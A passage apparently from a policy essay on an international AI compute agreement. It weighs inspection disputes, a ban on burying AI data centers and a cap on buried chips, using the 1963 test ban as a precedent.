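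Somebody would also have to settle disputes. The draft's consensus rule would let the United States or China block a ruling, so the clause needs a default. An owner who admits inspectors could keep the disputed cover until a decision, while one who refuses would have to remove it. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation, or treat it as evidence of a more serious one.

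### The case for banning burial

A flat ban on buried AI data centers would avoid most of these arguments. Any AI chips found underground would be a violation, even if the owner had put them there for protection. A ban would also help if inspections broke down, because satellites could still watch data centers on the surface.

Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union then moved their tests underground and continued for decades. Companies might likewise move AI training underground if an agreement regulated surface sites strictly and buried ones loosely.

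The main objection to a ban is that states would refuse it. Governments that have seen drones and missiles hit data centers will want some of their computing underground, and many possible attackers would not be parties to the agreement. The ban would also need exemptions for data centers already in mines and bunkers.

Protection can also make states more willing to declare their sites. Baker and colleagues list shielding, along with deterrence, as a way to reduce the risk that a declaration helps an attacker. A flat ban on protection would hurt honest states more than dishonest ones. An honest state would have to tell its rivals where its sites are and give up its best defense against them, while a cheater could still put its chips in an ordinary factory.

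A ban would be easier to accept if it let each country bury enough chips to run essential services but not enough to train a large model quickly. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 20,000 H100-equivalents would take about 19 months to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations, compared with 69 days for the 150 MW mine. The limit on chips would have to apply to all of a country's buried sites combined, because ten sites with 20,000 each could finish the same run in about two months if fast cables connected them.
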